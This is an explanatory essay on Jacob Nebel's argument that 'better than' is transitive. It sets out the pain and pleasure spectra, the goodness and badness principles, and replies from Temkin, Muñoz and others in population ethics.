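# Jacob Nebel's defense of the transitivity of "better than"

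## Why have some philosophers denied that "better than" is transitive?

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what makes things good or bad, and what makes one thing better than another. Most value theorists, like most economists, assume that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Larry Temkin's *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987) used puzzles from Derek Parfit about the value of populations to question whether "better than" is transitive. Stuart Rachels (1998) argued that it is not, using a series of longer and longer pains, an example that Temkin then developed. Jacob Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, answers both by mixing good and bad experiences in their examples. He argues that their judgements then lead to conclusions much harder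 to believe than a failure of transitivity.

The principle concerns how things compare all things considered, so comparisons that switch from one respect to another can't refute it. If flat A is cheaper than flat B, and B is brighter than flat C, it doesn't follow that A is cheaper or brighter than C. Nebel states the principle for any bearers of value, including experiences, whole lives and outcomes, so a single triple that violated it would refute it. Writers on the subject often call betterness "intransitive" when they mean only that such a triple exists. Carlson points out in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that the strict word is "nontransitive".

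The alleged counterexamples to transitivity are mostly betterness cycles, series in which each item is better than the next and yet the last is better than the first. Nebel calls someone who accepts that there are such cycles, or could be, a cyclist. A person could reject transitivity without being a cyclist, for example by holding that A is better than B and B is better than C, while A and C are equally good. But the strongest arguments against transitivity involve apparent cycles.

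### The pain series

Nebel takes an example from Rachels with 26 outcomes, labelled A to Z. A contains one year of excruciating agony, perhaps the worst torture the reader can imagine. In each later outcome, the pain is slightly less intense but lasts twice as long, so it lasts two years in B and four in C. In Z, the pain lasts 2^25 (33,554,432) years but is no worse than a hangnail or a fading mosquito bite. Every life in the series has the same total length and is neutral apart from the pain, perhaps because the person is unconscious for the rest of it.

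To many people, A seems better than B, B better than C, and so on down to Z, but Z seems better than A. If all these judgements are right, "better than" is not transitive. A matching series starts with a year of ecstasy and ends with 2^25 years of mild pleasure. Each outcome seems better than the one before it, yet the year of ecstasy seems better than the last outcome.

Temkin calls this kind of case a spectrum argument: each step trades a small loss in one dimension for a large gain in another. The exact numbers matter little. In Rachels's 1998 version, which Carlson quotes, the duration grows a hundredfold at each step and the last pain lasts 10^50 years. A version that Temkin published in 1996 starts from two years of torture and doubles the duration at each step. A reader who thinks that doubling is too little to make up for the drop in intensity can multiply by five or a hundred instead.

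The argument also doesn't depend on absurdly long lives, because it can vary the number of people instead of the number of years. Kraut describes one of Temkin's cases in his review of Temkin's 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*. In the first outcome, ten people suffer from crushing depression nearly all the time. In the next, fifty people suffer from slightly less severe depression, and so on until an enormous population feels rather low once a month.

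### Why the judgements attract people

In the article *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) describes two questions he asks lecture audiences. The first is whether it would be better to have a pain of some intensity for some time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. At a lecture in 2012, all of the roughly forty people present chose the shorter pain. The second asks them to compare two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture that the victim afterwards forgets, and one with sixteen bites a month and no torture. All but one person preferred the life with the extra monthly bite, however long the lives might be. Temkin estimates that well over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked give these answers.

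That is a lecturer's impression, not a survey result, but the judgements are certainly common. The question about the slightly milder pain specifies no particular intensity or duration, and people answer it as a general truth, so their answer covers every step from A to Z. Their answer to the question about the mosquito bites covers the remaining comparison, between Z and A.

Rachels explains the judgement about the two ends of the series by saying that pains of vastly different intensity differ in kind, even though neighbouring pains differ only in degree. Temkin points to the effect on a person's life, which two years of torture would damage badly but a trivial discomfort would hardly affect, however long it lasted.

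According to *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample*, people may be relying on a mental shortcut called similarity-based decision-making. When two options are nearly alike in one dimension and far apart in another, we tend to ignore the first. We would then compare neighbours in the series only by duration, but the shortcut would not help us compare A and Z, which differ hugely in both dimensions. If so, the intuitions are weaker evidence than they seem, though showing that any particular one is false would take a further argument.

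One can keep transitivity by adding up a pain's badness over time, so that its total badness is its intensity multiplied by its duration. Suppose A's pain has an arbitrary intensity of 100, and each later pain is nine-tenths as intense as the one before.

| Outcome | Years | Intensity | Intensity × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| C | 4 | 81 | 324 |
| D | 8 | 72.9 | 583.2 |
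| Z | 33,554,432 | about 7.2 | about 241 million |

Each step multiplies the total by 2 × 0.9, or 1.8, so every outcome comes out worse than its predecessor, as people judge. But Z also comes out worse than A, with a total about 2.4 million times as large. Z would still come out worse if the intensity fell more steeply, as long as each pain kept more than half the intensity of the one before it, because the total would still rise at every step. An additive theory therefore rules out a cycle, and anyone who accepts such a theory must reject the judgement that the hangnail is better than the agony.

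Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by their sum of well-being, reject the claim that no number of trivial benefits can outweigh terrible suffering. Temkin grants that they are consistent but thinks few people will follow them. He asks us to suppose that an innocent person must suffer unbearable agony for years so that a great many others can each have one lick of a lollipop. Most of us, he says, would deny that any number of licks could make up for the agony.

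Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve raised a technical objection in 2003. They argued that the general claims behind the example do not guarantee that the series ever reaches a mild pain, much as Achilles in Zeno's paradox never seems to catch the tortoise. If the drops in intensity shrink fast enough, the pains can keep getting milder without ever falling below some fixed level. Intensities of 5 + 100/n, for instance, fall as n grows but never reach 5. Carlson repairs the argument by fixing one size of drop for the whole series, so that it reaches a mild pain in a finite number of steps. He adds that human beings can probably distinguish only finitely many levels of pain. He leaves open whether the repaired argument is sound.

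### From pains to populations

Much of the interest in these series comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that, for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. His own statement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes, begins with a population of at least ten billion people. Parfit found the conclusion unacceptable, and many philosophers agree, but a series of apparently harmless steps leads to it.

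In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Arrhenius (2022) gives a version of the reasoning, illustrated here with invented numbers. Population A has ten billion people, each with a welfare of 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding ten billion more people at 81 looks like an improvement, since the original people gain and the newcomers' lives are also well worth living. Then bringing everyone to 92 looks like another improvement, since it raises the average from 91 and removes the inequality. The resulting population, B, has twenty billion people, each slightly worse off than the people in A.

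The same two moves lead from B to C, which has forty billion people slightly worse off than those in B, and eventually to Z, a vast population whose members have lives barely worth living. Each population seems better than the one before it. If "better than" is transitive, then Z is better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

Without transitivity, the chain does not imply that Z is better than A. We can say that B is better than A, that C is better than B, and so on to Z, and still say that A is better than Z. Arrhenius notes that denying transitivity is attractive because it lets us keep every judgement about the populations without contradicting ourselves. But we must then accept a betterness cycle, which raises the question of whether anybody can make sense of one.

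### How a cycle could be possible

Some philosophers think that nobody can coherently deny that "better than" is transitive. John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the phrase's meaning, so a cycle is as impossible as a married bachelor. Temkin accepts that Broome can use the words that way, but says there is another use, on which "A is better than B" means that, from an impartial point of view and with every relevant factor taken into account, there is most reason to rank A as more desirable. Whether that relation is transitive depends on what the good is like, so a definition can't settle it.

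He contrasts two views of goodness. On what he calls the internal aspects view, how good an outcome is depends only on the features of that outcome, so we can, at least in principle, score each outcome by itself. One outcome is better than another if its score is higher. "Better than" is therefore transitive, because "higher than" is a transitive relation among numbers. If A scores 10, B scores 8 and C scores 5, then A must be better than C. The view also implies that a third option cannot affect how A compares with B.

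On the essentially comparative view, an outcome may have no goodness on its own, or its own goodness may have no special bearing on how it compares with another outcome. The factors that matter, or their weight, can change with the alternative. For example, Temkin thinks that in the pain series we roughly multiply intensity by duration when we compare A with B, but consider how each pain affects a life when we compare A with Z. If different comparisons use different criteria, there is no reason to expect "better than" to be transitive.

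Kraut gives the everyday example of a league of three baseball teams in which A always beats B because of its pitching, B always beats C because of its batting, and C always beats A because of its clever use of statistics. He thinks there is a good case for calling A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, since a different strength decides each matchup. A defender of transitivity will answer that always beating a team is not the same as being better than it, and that a team's quality is some fixed combination of its pitching, batting and strategy. But the defender is then assuming the internal aspects view for baseball teams, which is the view in dispute.

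The essentially comparative view allows for cycles but doesn't establish that there are any. Temkin used to conclude from the spectrum arguments that "better than" is not transitive. He now describes them as impossibility arguments, which show that transitivity, the judgement about neighbouring pains and the judgement about the two ends cannot all be true, and he cannot decide which to give up. Readers who find both judgements compelling may still become cyclists, whom Nebel sets out to refute.

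### The worry about choice

If the cyclist is right, the options in the pain series form a cycle, so each has a better alternative. Whichever one we choose, we seem to have had more reason to choose another.

Temkin shows how much ordinary reasoning would be undermined if "better than" were not transitive. Someone choosing among seven cars will typically compare two, drop the worse one, compare the other with the next car, and buy the one left after six comparisons. That makes sense only if a car dropped earlier can't be better than the one left at the end. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, also assumes transitivity, and much of economics rests on it. Intransitive preferences also expose people to a "money pump". A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who starts with C, will pay a little to swap it for B, a little more to swap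 B for A, and more again to get back to C.

Cycles also create a problem for moral theories on which we should bring about the best outcome. Arrhenius considers the usual formulation, on which an action is right only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. When the outcomes form a cycle, each is worse than some other, so every action is wrong. One could accept that such situations exist and advise people to avoid them, but Arrhenius finds this implausible because it should at least be logically possible for a person to avoid acting wrongly.

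Kraut is less alarmed. He finds the spectra contrived and doubts that we often face such choices in real life. If we did, we could use a second-best standard that does yield a ranking, or accept that we have passed over something better. This is sensible practical advice, but it does not resolve the difficulty of principle. Someone who must pick one of the 26 pains still wants to know which to pick, and on the cyclist's view, whichever she picks, another would have been better.

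Nebel, who traces the worry to Parfit, considers the hope that the crisis would stay mild. All the outcomes in the pain series are bad, and all those in the pleasure series are good. If every outcome is good, bad or neutral (neither good nor bad overall), then a cyclist who cannot find the best option can still prefer good outcomes to bad ones, and so choose any outcome in the pleasure series over any in the pain series. But this works only if no cycle contains both good and bad outcomes, and Nebel constructs a series, as compelling as the originals, that seems to contain both.

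## How does Nebel's argument work?

Nebel builds his mixed series by putting pleasure and pain into the same lives. He then uses two simple principles, one linking "good" to "better than" and one linking "bad" to "worse than", to rule out any cycle that contains both good and bad outcomes.

### Adding ecstasy to the pain series

Nebel supposes that adding three years of ecstasy to outcome A, with its year of excruciating agony, would make the life neutral overall. He then adds the same three years to every other outcome and calls the result the "bad spectrum with ecstasy". Z, for example, now has three years of ecstasy and 2^25 years of mild discomfort.

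Because every life contains the same ecstasy, the cyclist's judgements about the pains seem to carry over. Each outcome seems worse than the one before it, yet A seems worse than Z. But the outcomes are no longer all bad, since A is neutral by design. D seems clearly bad, because it combines eight years of pain not far short of agony with just enough ecstasy to make up for one year of agony. Anyone who disagrees about D can choose a later outcome.

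According to the badness principle, if x is bad and y is worse than x, then y is bad. For example, if a broken leg is bad and a broken back is worse, then a broken back is bad too. The principle doesn't cover things that are better than something bad. A sprained ankle is better than a broken leg, and may or may not be bad.

With this principle, the cyclist's judgements lead to a contradiction:

1. D is bad.
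2. E is worse than D, so E is bad.
3. F is worse than E, so F is bad, and the same reasoning applies to each later outcome until we reach Z. So Z is bad.
4. A is worse than Z, so A is bad.
5. But A is neutral, so A is not bad.

Each inference uses only the badness principle and one of the cyclist's own judgements about a pair of outcomes, so no step uses transitivity. Transitivity would let us infer that Z is worse than D, but Nebel never compares those two in the argument.

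Nebel concludes that the cyclist is wrong either about the neighbouring outcomes or about A and Z, though he is not certain which. One could avoid this conclusion by denying that any outcome in the series is bad. Nebel replies that a month of moderate pain is bad if anything is. At least one outcome in the series is surely worse than that, despite its three years of ecstasy, because its pain is so much longer and more intense. By the badness principle, that outcome is also bad.

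Nebel grants that someone could consistently accept the cycle of pure pains but reject the cycle with ecstasy added, but he thinks this position is not at all plausible. Temkin's essentially comparative view leaves some room for it, since it allows the weight of a factor to change with the alternatives. Still, anyone who takes this position would have to explain why equal ecstasy in both lives should change which of two pains is worse.

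The good spectrum with agony reverses the construction. Every life contains one year of agony, while the pleasure starts at three years of ecstasy, then doubles in length and weakens slightly at each step. Here Nebel uses the goodness principle: if x is good and y is better than x, then y is good. D, with 24 years of intense pleasure, seems good, so each later outcome, including Z, is good. A seems better than Z, so A must also be good, although it is neutral.

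### Doubts about the neutral life

Both arguments start from a life that contains a year of agony and is neutral overall. To make it plausible that such a life is possible, Nebel asks us to imagine choosing whether to create someone. If her life would contain a year of agony and otherwise only neutral years, it would be wrong to create her, other things being equal. But he thinks that adding enough years of ecstasy would surely make it no longer wrong. He uses this case only to weigh pleasure against pain from the outside, since the ethics of creating people raises its own difficulties.

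The choice of three years doesn't matter. A reader who thinks it takes thirty years of ecstasy to make up for a year of agony can put thirty years into every outcome and look further down the series for one that is bad. Because the pain doubles in length at each step, it soon far outlasts any fixed period of ecstasy.

Nebel allows that there may be no exact amount of ecstasy that makes A neutral, only a neutral range with vague edges. The first argument needs only an A that is definitely not bad, so we can include plenty of ecstasy and leave open whether A is neutral or good. The second needs only an A that is definitely not good, so we can include less ecstasy there, since the two series don't have to start from the same life.

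A more serious doubt is whether any amount of pleasure could make up for a year of agony. Nebel associates this doubt with *Tertium Quid* (1887), a book by the Victorian essayist Edmund Gurney. Gurney's best-known claim on the subject compares pains only with other pains. According to the online profile *Edmund Gurney*, he held that no amount of moderate suffering in many creatures can equal intolerable pain in one. *Pessimism about the Future* offers recent support for the wider claim about pleasure, arguing that it is as reasonable to believe as to deny that no amount of pleasure could counterbalance a single hour of torture by electric shock. Most people who make such judgements have never experienced severe torture, and even those who have may be unable to remember how bad it was.

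One reply is to shorten the agony. *Pessimism about the Future* itself considers a long and happy life containing 3,600 seconds of torture spread far apart, and grants that choosing death over such a life could look like a clear mistake. So perhaps pleasure can make up for one second of agony, even if it can't make up for a year. But shortening the agony weakens the argument's claim that A is worse than Z. If A contains one second of agony and the duration doubles at each step, Z contains 2^25 seconds of mild discomfort, which is just over a year. Many people would accept a second of agony to avoid a year with a hangnail.

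Nebel has a better reply, which leaves the agony as it is and adds the same amount of ecstasy to every outcome. Z contains only mild discomfort, so some amount of ecstasy would surely be enough to make that life good, and this is the amount we add. On the view he takes from Gurney, A is still bad, because no amount of pleasure can make up for its agony. Since B is worse than A, B is also bad, and so on down to Z, which must then be both good and bad. This version doesn't need the judgement that A is worse than Z. Someone could avoid the contradiction by calling every life in the series bad, but only if they thought that no amount of pleasure could make up for a hangnail.

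### The combined spectrum

Nebel considers his third series the most compelling. At each step, the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, while the pain becomes slightly less intense but lasts twice as long.

| Outcome | Years of pleasure | Kind of pleasure | Years of pain | Kind of pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,663,296 | mild | 1 | agony |
| B | 50,331,648 | slightly more intense | 2 | slightly less intense |
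| C | 25,165,824 | slightly more intense again | 4 | slightly less intense again |
| Y | 6 | just short of ecstasy | 16,777,216 | slightly worse than mild |
| Z | 3 | ecstasy | 33,554,432 | mild |

The lives are absurdly long, and Nebel suggests imagining creatures that don't get bored.

Each comparison combines two judgements that the cyclist already makes, one about pleasure and one about pain. B has half as much pleasure as A and twice as much pain, though the pleasure is only slightly more intense and the pain only slightly milder. So B seems worse than A on both counts, and the same is true at every later step. But Z seems better than A on both counts, because Z has ecstasy and mild pain, while A has mild pleasure and agony.

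Nebel numbers his claims about this series (9) to (12), following eight about the first two:

- (9) Each outcome is worse than the one before it.
- (10) Z is better than A.
- (11) At least one outcome is good or bad.
- (12) The outcomes are not all good, and they are not all bad.

Given the goodness and badness principles, these claims can't all be true. By (11), some outcome K is good or bad.

Suppose first that K is bad. By (9), L is worse than K, so L is bad, and repeating this step shows that every outcome from L to Z is bad. By (10), A is worse than Z, so A is bad too. B is worse than A, so B is also bad, and the same reasoning applies to each outcome through J. So every outcome is bad, which contradicts (12).

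Now suppose that K is good. By (9), J is better than K, so J is good, and by the same reasoning so is every earlier outcome back to A. By (10), Z is better than A, so Z is good. Then Y is good because it is better than Z, and so on back to L. So every outcome is good, which also contradicts (12).

The same proof works for any betterness cycle, and shows that its members are all good, all bad, or all neither good nor bad. Nebel credits Erik Carlson with observing in 2013 that the badness principle implies that either all or none of a cycle's members are bad. He also cites Sven Danielsson's *The Refutation of Cyclic Evaluations* (1996), which makes a similar point about how worthy of choice the options are. Nebel had worked on the argument since at least 2012, when he wrote *Crossing the Zero Level*, a junior paper at Princeton. Temkin cited that paper in 2014 and connected it with Parfit's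 worry about choice.

### Why this version is harder to resist

The combined spectrum doesn't require a neutral life, so nobody has to decide how much ecstasy makes up for a year of agony. Claim (11) is also weaker than its counterparts in the other two series, because it requires only an outcome that is either good or bad, while the first argument requires a bad outcome and the second requires a good one.

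Claim (12) is stronger than its counterparts, since it rules out both an entirely good series and an entirely bad one. Nebel defends it by showing that people on both sides of the dispute should accept it. Cyclists think that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as enough ecstasy, and that no amount of mild pain is as bad as enough agony. So they should judge A worse than a few minutes of mild pain and Z better than a few minutes of mild pleasure, at least if we choose suitable durations. They should therefore call A bad and Z good.

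Those who think that a long enough mild pleasure or pain can outweigh a short intense one should say the opposite. Suppose we multiply intensity by duration and subtract the pain from the pleasure. Suppose also that agony and ecstasy both have an intensity of 100, and that each intensity changes by a tenth at each step, as in the earlier additive example. Then A scores about +723 million and Z about −241 million. A to N are good and O to Z are bad, so (12) is still true. This involves no contradiction, because every outcome scores lower than the one before it and an additive theorist rejects (10).

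For the cyclist, the contradiction needs fewer premises than the general proof uses. If A is bad and each later outcome is worse than the one before it, the badness principle alone implies that Z is bad. If Z is good and each earlier outcome is better than the one after it, the goodness principle alone implies that A is good. Neither inference uses (10), so a cyclist who calls A bad and Z good can't avoid the contradiction by giving up only one of the principles.

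A cyclist could instead reject (11) and say that every outcome in the combined spectrum is neither good nor bad. Nebel argues that this position would extend to all outcomes, so nothing would be good or bad. His example is five hundred years of excruciating agony, which is bad if anything is. It is worse than fifty years of slightly more intense agony plus a vast amount of mild pleasure, and the second outcome could belong to a similar cycle.

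This comparison is not enough by itself, because the badness principle implies only that anything worse than a bad outcome is also bad. The five hundred years could therefore be bad even if everything in the cycle were neutral. The argument needs a cycle containing something worse than the five hundred years. We can build one by starting a new combined spectrum with a thousand years of fiercer agony and some mild pleasure. A cyclist who thinks that mild pleasure can't make up for agony will judge this first outcome worse than the five hundred years. If the five hundred years are bad, the first outcome is too, so the new cycle has a bad member. To keep every such cycle free of good and bad outcomes, the cyclist must deny that five hundred years of agony are bad.

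So a cyclist who accepts (9) and (10) has two options. She can reject the goodness and badness principles and concede that, somewhere between A and Z, a bad life comes just before a life that is worse but not bad. Or she can keep the principles and deny that anything is good or bad, even a lifetime of torture.

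## Can opponents of transitivity escape the argument?

A cyclist who gives up the goodness and badness principles has to accept that something can be better than a good thing without being good itself. Aristotle may have accepted this, since he allows, in a passage of the *Topics* that Nebel cites, that a thing that isn't good may be preferable to one that is. Nebel finds both principles obvious and admits he has no decisive argument for them, but he offers several considerations in their favour.

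### Monotonicity

Both principles are instances of monotonicity, a general claim about adjectives that come in degrees: if x is F and y is more F than x, then y is F, provided the standard for F stays fixed. Suppose Sally is tall for a kindergartener. Muggsy Bogues, a famously short professional basketball player, is taller than Sally but isn't tall for a basketball player. This doesn't violate monotonicity, because the standard has changed, and both are tall by the kindergarten standard.

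Linguists and philosophers widely accept monotonicity, and Nebel shows that it follows from both main kinds of theory about such adjectives. In one kind, "tall" relates people to degrees of height, and someone counts as tall if her height is at least as great as the context requires. If Ann meets this standard and Beth is taller than Ann, then Beth meets it too. This reasoning assumes that "at least as great as" is transitive, so Nebel grants that applying the reasoning to "good" would beg the question, and he gives another derivation. Linguists generally assume that someone who has one degree of height also has every lower degree, so a person who is six feet tall is also five feet tall. If Ann is tall and Beth is taller, then Beth has every degree of height that Ann has, including one that meets the standard.

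The linguist Ewan Klein instead defined "taller" in terms of "tall". On his theory, Muggsy is taller than Sally if, relative to some comparison class, he counts as tall and she doesn't. Suppose monotonicity failed, so that in a single context Muggsy is taller than Sally and Sally is tall, but Muggsy isn't. Relative to that context's comparison class, Sally would count as tall and Muggsy wouldn't, so by Klein's definition she would be taller than him. Each would then be taller than the other, which is impossible.

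These derivations are a weaker argument against the cyclist than they seem, because both theories already rule out cycles. Nebel doesn't draw this consequence, but the proof is short. Suppose x is better than y, and y is better than z. On Klein's theory, there is a class relative to which x counts as good and y doesn't. If z also counted as good relative to that class, z would be better than y, which contradicts the supposition that y is better than z. So z doesn't count as good relative to that class, and x is better than z. On the degree theory, x has every degree of goodness that y has and more, and y has every degree that z has and more. So x has every degree that z has and more, which again makes x better than z.

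A cyclist must therefore reject both theories, at least for "better", so she has little reason to worry about their other consequences. But Nebel can still ask what she would replace the theories with. Her premises use "better than", and we can't be convinced by them unless we know what that phrase means.

### Temkin's hairy heads

Temkin accepts monotonicity for "tall" but seems to deny it for "hairy", using a series he takes from Ryan Wasserman. The first head has very many evenly spread hairs. At each step the hairs are spread slightly less evenly, but there are many more of them, so each head seems hairier than the one before. Eventually we reach a head with a bald spot six inches across. Monotonicity would imply that this head is hairy, but Temkin thinks that any head with such a spot is bald, however much hair surrounds the spot.

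Nebel reports that Temkin thinks we have different criteria for "hairy" and "hairier than". A tiny change in the pattern of hair might determine whether a head counts as hairy, but it can't by itself determine which of two heads is hairier. He suggests that this is possible because hairiness depends on both the number of hairs and their distribution, whereas tallness depends only on height. The value of a pleasure also depends on more than one thing, so "good" might work like "hairy". A slight drop in intensity could stop a life from being good, even though many extra years of pleasure made it better than the life before it.

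Nebel replies that if the number of hairs helps determine which head is hairier, it should also help determine whether a head is hairy. He finds it incredible that a sharp line separates hairy heads from the rest, though he grants that there are powerful arguments for one. But he thinks it absurd that a barely noticeable change in the pattern could stop a head from being hairy however much hair we added, even though enough added hair would make it hairier than it was before the change. We could define a "hairy" head as one with at least a certain number of hairs and no bald spot above a certain size. But our ordinary word "hairier" would not be the comparative of that adjective, just as "odder" is not the comparative of "odd" in arithmetic.

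The example is itself a spectrum argument, so anyone who doubts that the pains form a cycle will have similar doubts about the heads. It therefore gives opponents of transitivity little independent support.

### Wanting and preferring

Nebel thinks that even if monotonicity fails for "hairy", we have a separate reason to accept it for "good" and "bad", because they are connected with what we have reason to want. He starts from Parfit's view that a good thing is one whose nature would give us strong reasons to want or choose it, and that we have stronger reasons to want a better thing. If x is good and y is better, we have strong reasons to want x and even stronger reasons to want y, so it seems impossible that we could lack strong reasons to want y. As Nebel notes, a cyclist could object that this assumes monotonicity for the strength of reasons.

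He therefore turns to Temkin's own account, on which y is better than x if we have most reason to prefer y. If the goodness principle were false, it could be true that we ought to want x and ought to prefer y to x, but false that we ought to want y. Nebel doesn't see how anyone could want x, prefer y to x, and not want y, though he understands how people come to have intransitive preferences and accepts the evidence that they often do. Such a person might want to go to Rome, prefer to go to Paris, and have no desire to go to Paris. Nebel explains the oddity by saying that desires and preferences depend on each other. Many decision theorists derive the strength of desires from preferences, while some philosophers define preferences in terms of desires.

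One of the paper's referees suggested a parallel with belief. On some theories, believing something takes more confidence when more is at stake. A man might then believe that a shop is open but not that a mushroom is safe, even though he is more confident about the mushroom, because a mistake about it could kill him. Nebel suspects that desires don't depend on stakes in this way, but he doesn't defend that claim.

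A cyclist could also point out that decision theorists usually derive desires only from transitive preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of strengths to her desires can match all three preferences. So the usual theory can't explain how desires and preferences are related in a cycle. But the combination that Nebel finds impossible involves only two options. Learning that the woman also has a cyclic preference involving Madrid doesn't make her attitudes to Rome and Paris easier to understand.

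Opponents of transitivity could also deny that we always have more reason to choose the better option. For example, they could accept the proposal in *Making Non-Transitive Betterness Behave* (2018), which gives two functions that turn a non-transitive ranking of value into a transitive ranking of what to do. But Temkin explains "better" in terms of reasons for preference, so he would have to change his account to give Nebel a similar reply.

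### Doing without the general principles

Nebel also has a fallback argument in case the cyclist rejects both principles. The combined spectrum runs from mild pleasure with agony to ecstasy with mild pain, and we can ask whether each life in it is bad if the one before it is bad. The cyclist's reasons for calling B worse than A also seem to be good reasons for saying that B is bad if A is.

If A is bad, twenty-five claims of this kind imply that Z is bad, and the inference needs no general principle about "bad". But the cyclist thinks that A is bad and Z is good. She must therefore reject at least one of the twenty-five claims while accepting all twenty-five comparisons, and Nebel sees no principled reason to treat the claims differently from the comparisons.

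An opponent of transitivity could reply that we often go wrong when we reason through long chains of this kind. Losing one hair never seems to make a person bald, but losing all of them does. Similarly, one of the twenty-five claims may be false even though each looks true. But then she needs to explain why, given the same facts about pleasure and pain, we judge wrongly whether a life is bad but not whether it is worse than another.

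Nebel says none of these considerations is decisive alone, but he thinks that together they count strongly against rejecting the principles. The fallback is probably the hardest to answer, since it doesn't rely on a theory of adjectives or of reasons.

### Could "good" be like "tall"?

A cyclist who keeps the principles has to deny that anything is good or bad. Nebel thinks this refutes her view, because it is much more obvious that a year of agony is bad than that the comparisons in the spectrum arguments are all correct. But the cyclist might try to make the denial more believable by saying that things are good or bad only relative to something else.

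Temkin's essentially comparative view doesn't already commit him to this. Every outcome could still be good, bad or neutral, even if its own goodness didn't settle how it compares with others.

"Good" may work like "tall." A person is tall only relative to a standard, as when a child is tall for a six-year-old, but we can still say which of two people is taller. J. M. E. McTaggart considered a similar view of value in 1927. On this view, pain is bad in that it makes any life containing it worse than that life would otherwise have been. This may be enough for practical purposes, since we can try to make lives better without knowing whether any life is good.

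McTaggart rejected the view because of cases like a life that contains only undeserved suffering. It would be undesirable for anyone to live that life, and the world would be worse if someone did. The best explanation seems to be that the life is simply bad. If it were bad by some standards and good by others, such as one set by even worse lives, it would be hard to explain why adding it makes the world worse when it counts as good.

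The cyclist could say that this life is bad by every standard. But if any outcome in a combined spectrum is worse than this life, the badness principle implies that the outcome is bad by every standard too. The cyclist's comparisons then imply the same of every other member of the cycle, including those that seem good.

Nebel has a further objection that doesn't depend on McTaggart's. Suppose we fix a standard, such as a world without sentient beings, and call an outcome good if it is better than that world and bad if it is worse. Relative to this standard, A still seems bad and Z good. Monotonicity applies within a fixed context even for "tall", so the cyclist's comparisons lead to the same contradiction.

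### Value relative to a reference point

A more radical cyclist could say that even "better than" is relative. Who is taller than whom doesn't depend on a standard, but in special relativity the order of some events depends on the frame of reference. In a 2015 paper, Nebel had himself proposed that value might work similarly. There would be many betterness relations rather than one, each tied to a reference point such as the status quo or the outcome people expect.

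Nebel illustrates the idea with Robert Adams's example of Helen Keller. Adams supposes that Keller would have had a happier life had she not become deafblind. Before she lost her sight and hearing, people had reason to hope, for her sake, that she would keep them. But the happier life would have contained very little of what she came to care about, so it is reasonable not to wish afterwards that she had lived it. Adams doesn't explain the case in terms of reference points, but Nebel suggests that the happier life was better for her from the earlier standpoint but not from the later one.

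The idea would let the cyclist say of the combined spectrum that B is worse than A from the reference points of A and B, that C is worse than B from those of B and C, and so on, but that Z is better than A from those of A and Z. The goodness and badness principles apply only while the reference point stays fixed, so we couldn't use them to infer that if one member of the cycle is good or bad, all the others are too. The idea also helps with McTaggart's objection. A life of pure suffering could be bad from every reference point, as long as no member of the spectrum is worse than it from every reference point.

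But Nebel argues that the contradiction returns if we choose a neutral reference point outside the series. Suppose we are deciding whether to create a person, and the 26 outcomes are lives she could have. From this position, each life still seems worse than the one before it, but Z seems better than A. A also seems bad and Z seems good. All these judgements now share one reference point, so the two principles apply to them.

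The cyclist could deny that, from the neutral reference point, each life is worse than the one before it. But the judgement that each life is worse is just as compelling here as it was in the original argument. If she is willing to give it up here, she could have given it up there and kept transitivity.

She could also claim that people can't hold a reference point fixed and shift to a new one whenever they consider a new pair. Nebel calls this a strange and unmotivated claim about our psychology. The hypothesis that people use a mental shortcut to compare similar options might partly support this claim, but it would also give us a reason to distrust the cyclist's judgements. Nebel allows that there may be another way to call some of the outcomes good and others bad, though he doesn't know what it would be.

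### Fixed scores with several dimensions

Neither Temkin nor Rachels seems to have published a direct reply to Nebel's paper. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, cites it as an important defence of transitivity but doesn't discuss its argument. But he describes a way for cycles to arise that doesn't depend on Temkin's essentially comparative view.

Temkin thinks that if each outcome had a fixed score, "better than" would be transitive. Muñoz points out that this follows only if we can rank the scores like numbers on a line. If a score has several parts, there can be a cycle even though every score is fixed. He borrows an example from the philosopher Toby Handfield, who invented the adjective "ertnog". One object is more ertnog than another if it is at least two inches taller, or if their heights differ by less than two inches and it is heavier. Suppose A is 11 inches tall and weighs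 5 pounds, B is 12 inches and 4 pounds, and C is 13 inches and 3 pounds. Then A is more ertnog than B, B is more ertnog than C, and C is more ertnog than A.

Ingmar Persson had also argued that goodness could depend only on an outcome's own features even if "better than" is not transitive. Temkin's *Reply to Persson* (2014) argues that Persson's version of the view loses many features of practical reasoning that most of its supporters want to keep. Muñoz goes further by giving exact rules. One of his examples has 100 populations, each with ten times as many people as the one before but slightly lower welfare.

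| Population | Number of people | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10^11 | 100 | 10^13 |
| P2 | 10^12 | 99 | 9.9 × 10^13 |
| P99 | 10^109 | 2 | 2 × 10^109 |
| P100 | 10^110 | 1 | 10^110 |

Each population has a fixed score with two parts, its average welfare and its total welfare. If two averages differ by less than 99, the population with the higher total is better. If they differ by 99 or more, the one with the higher average is better. So P2 is better than P1, P3 is better than P2, and so on to P100, but P1 is better than P100. Muñoz calls the rules simplistic, but he thinks this is a better model of the cycle than Temkin's, because average and total welfare are two genuine ways a population can be good.

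Muñoz doesn't say which of the populations are good overall, rather than just good in one way. His rule can be extended to answer this, although neither he nor Nebel draws this inference. Suppose a population is good if it is better than one whose members all have neutral lives, with an average and a total of zero. Then all 100 populations are good. The goodness principle also holds. Anything better than a good population has a higher total or a higher average, so at least one of the two is positive, and both must be because a population's average and total always have the same sign. The badness principle holds for the same reason. A cyclist can therefore accept this cycle and both principles, since Nebel's proof allows cycles whose members are all good.

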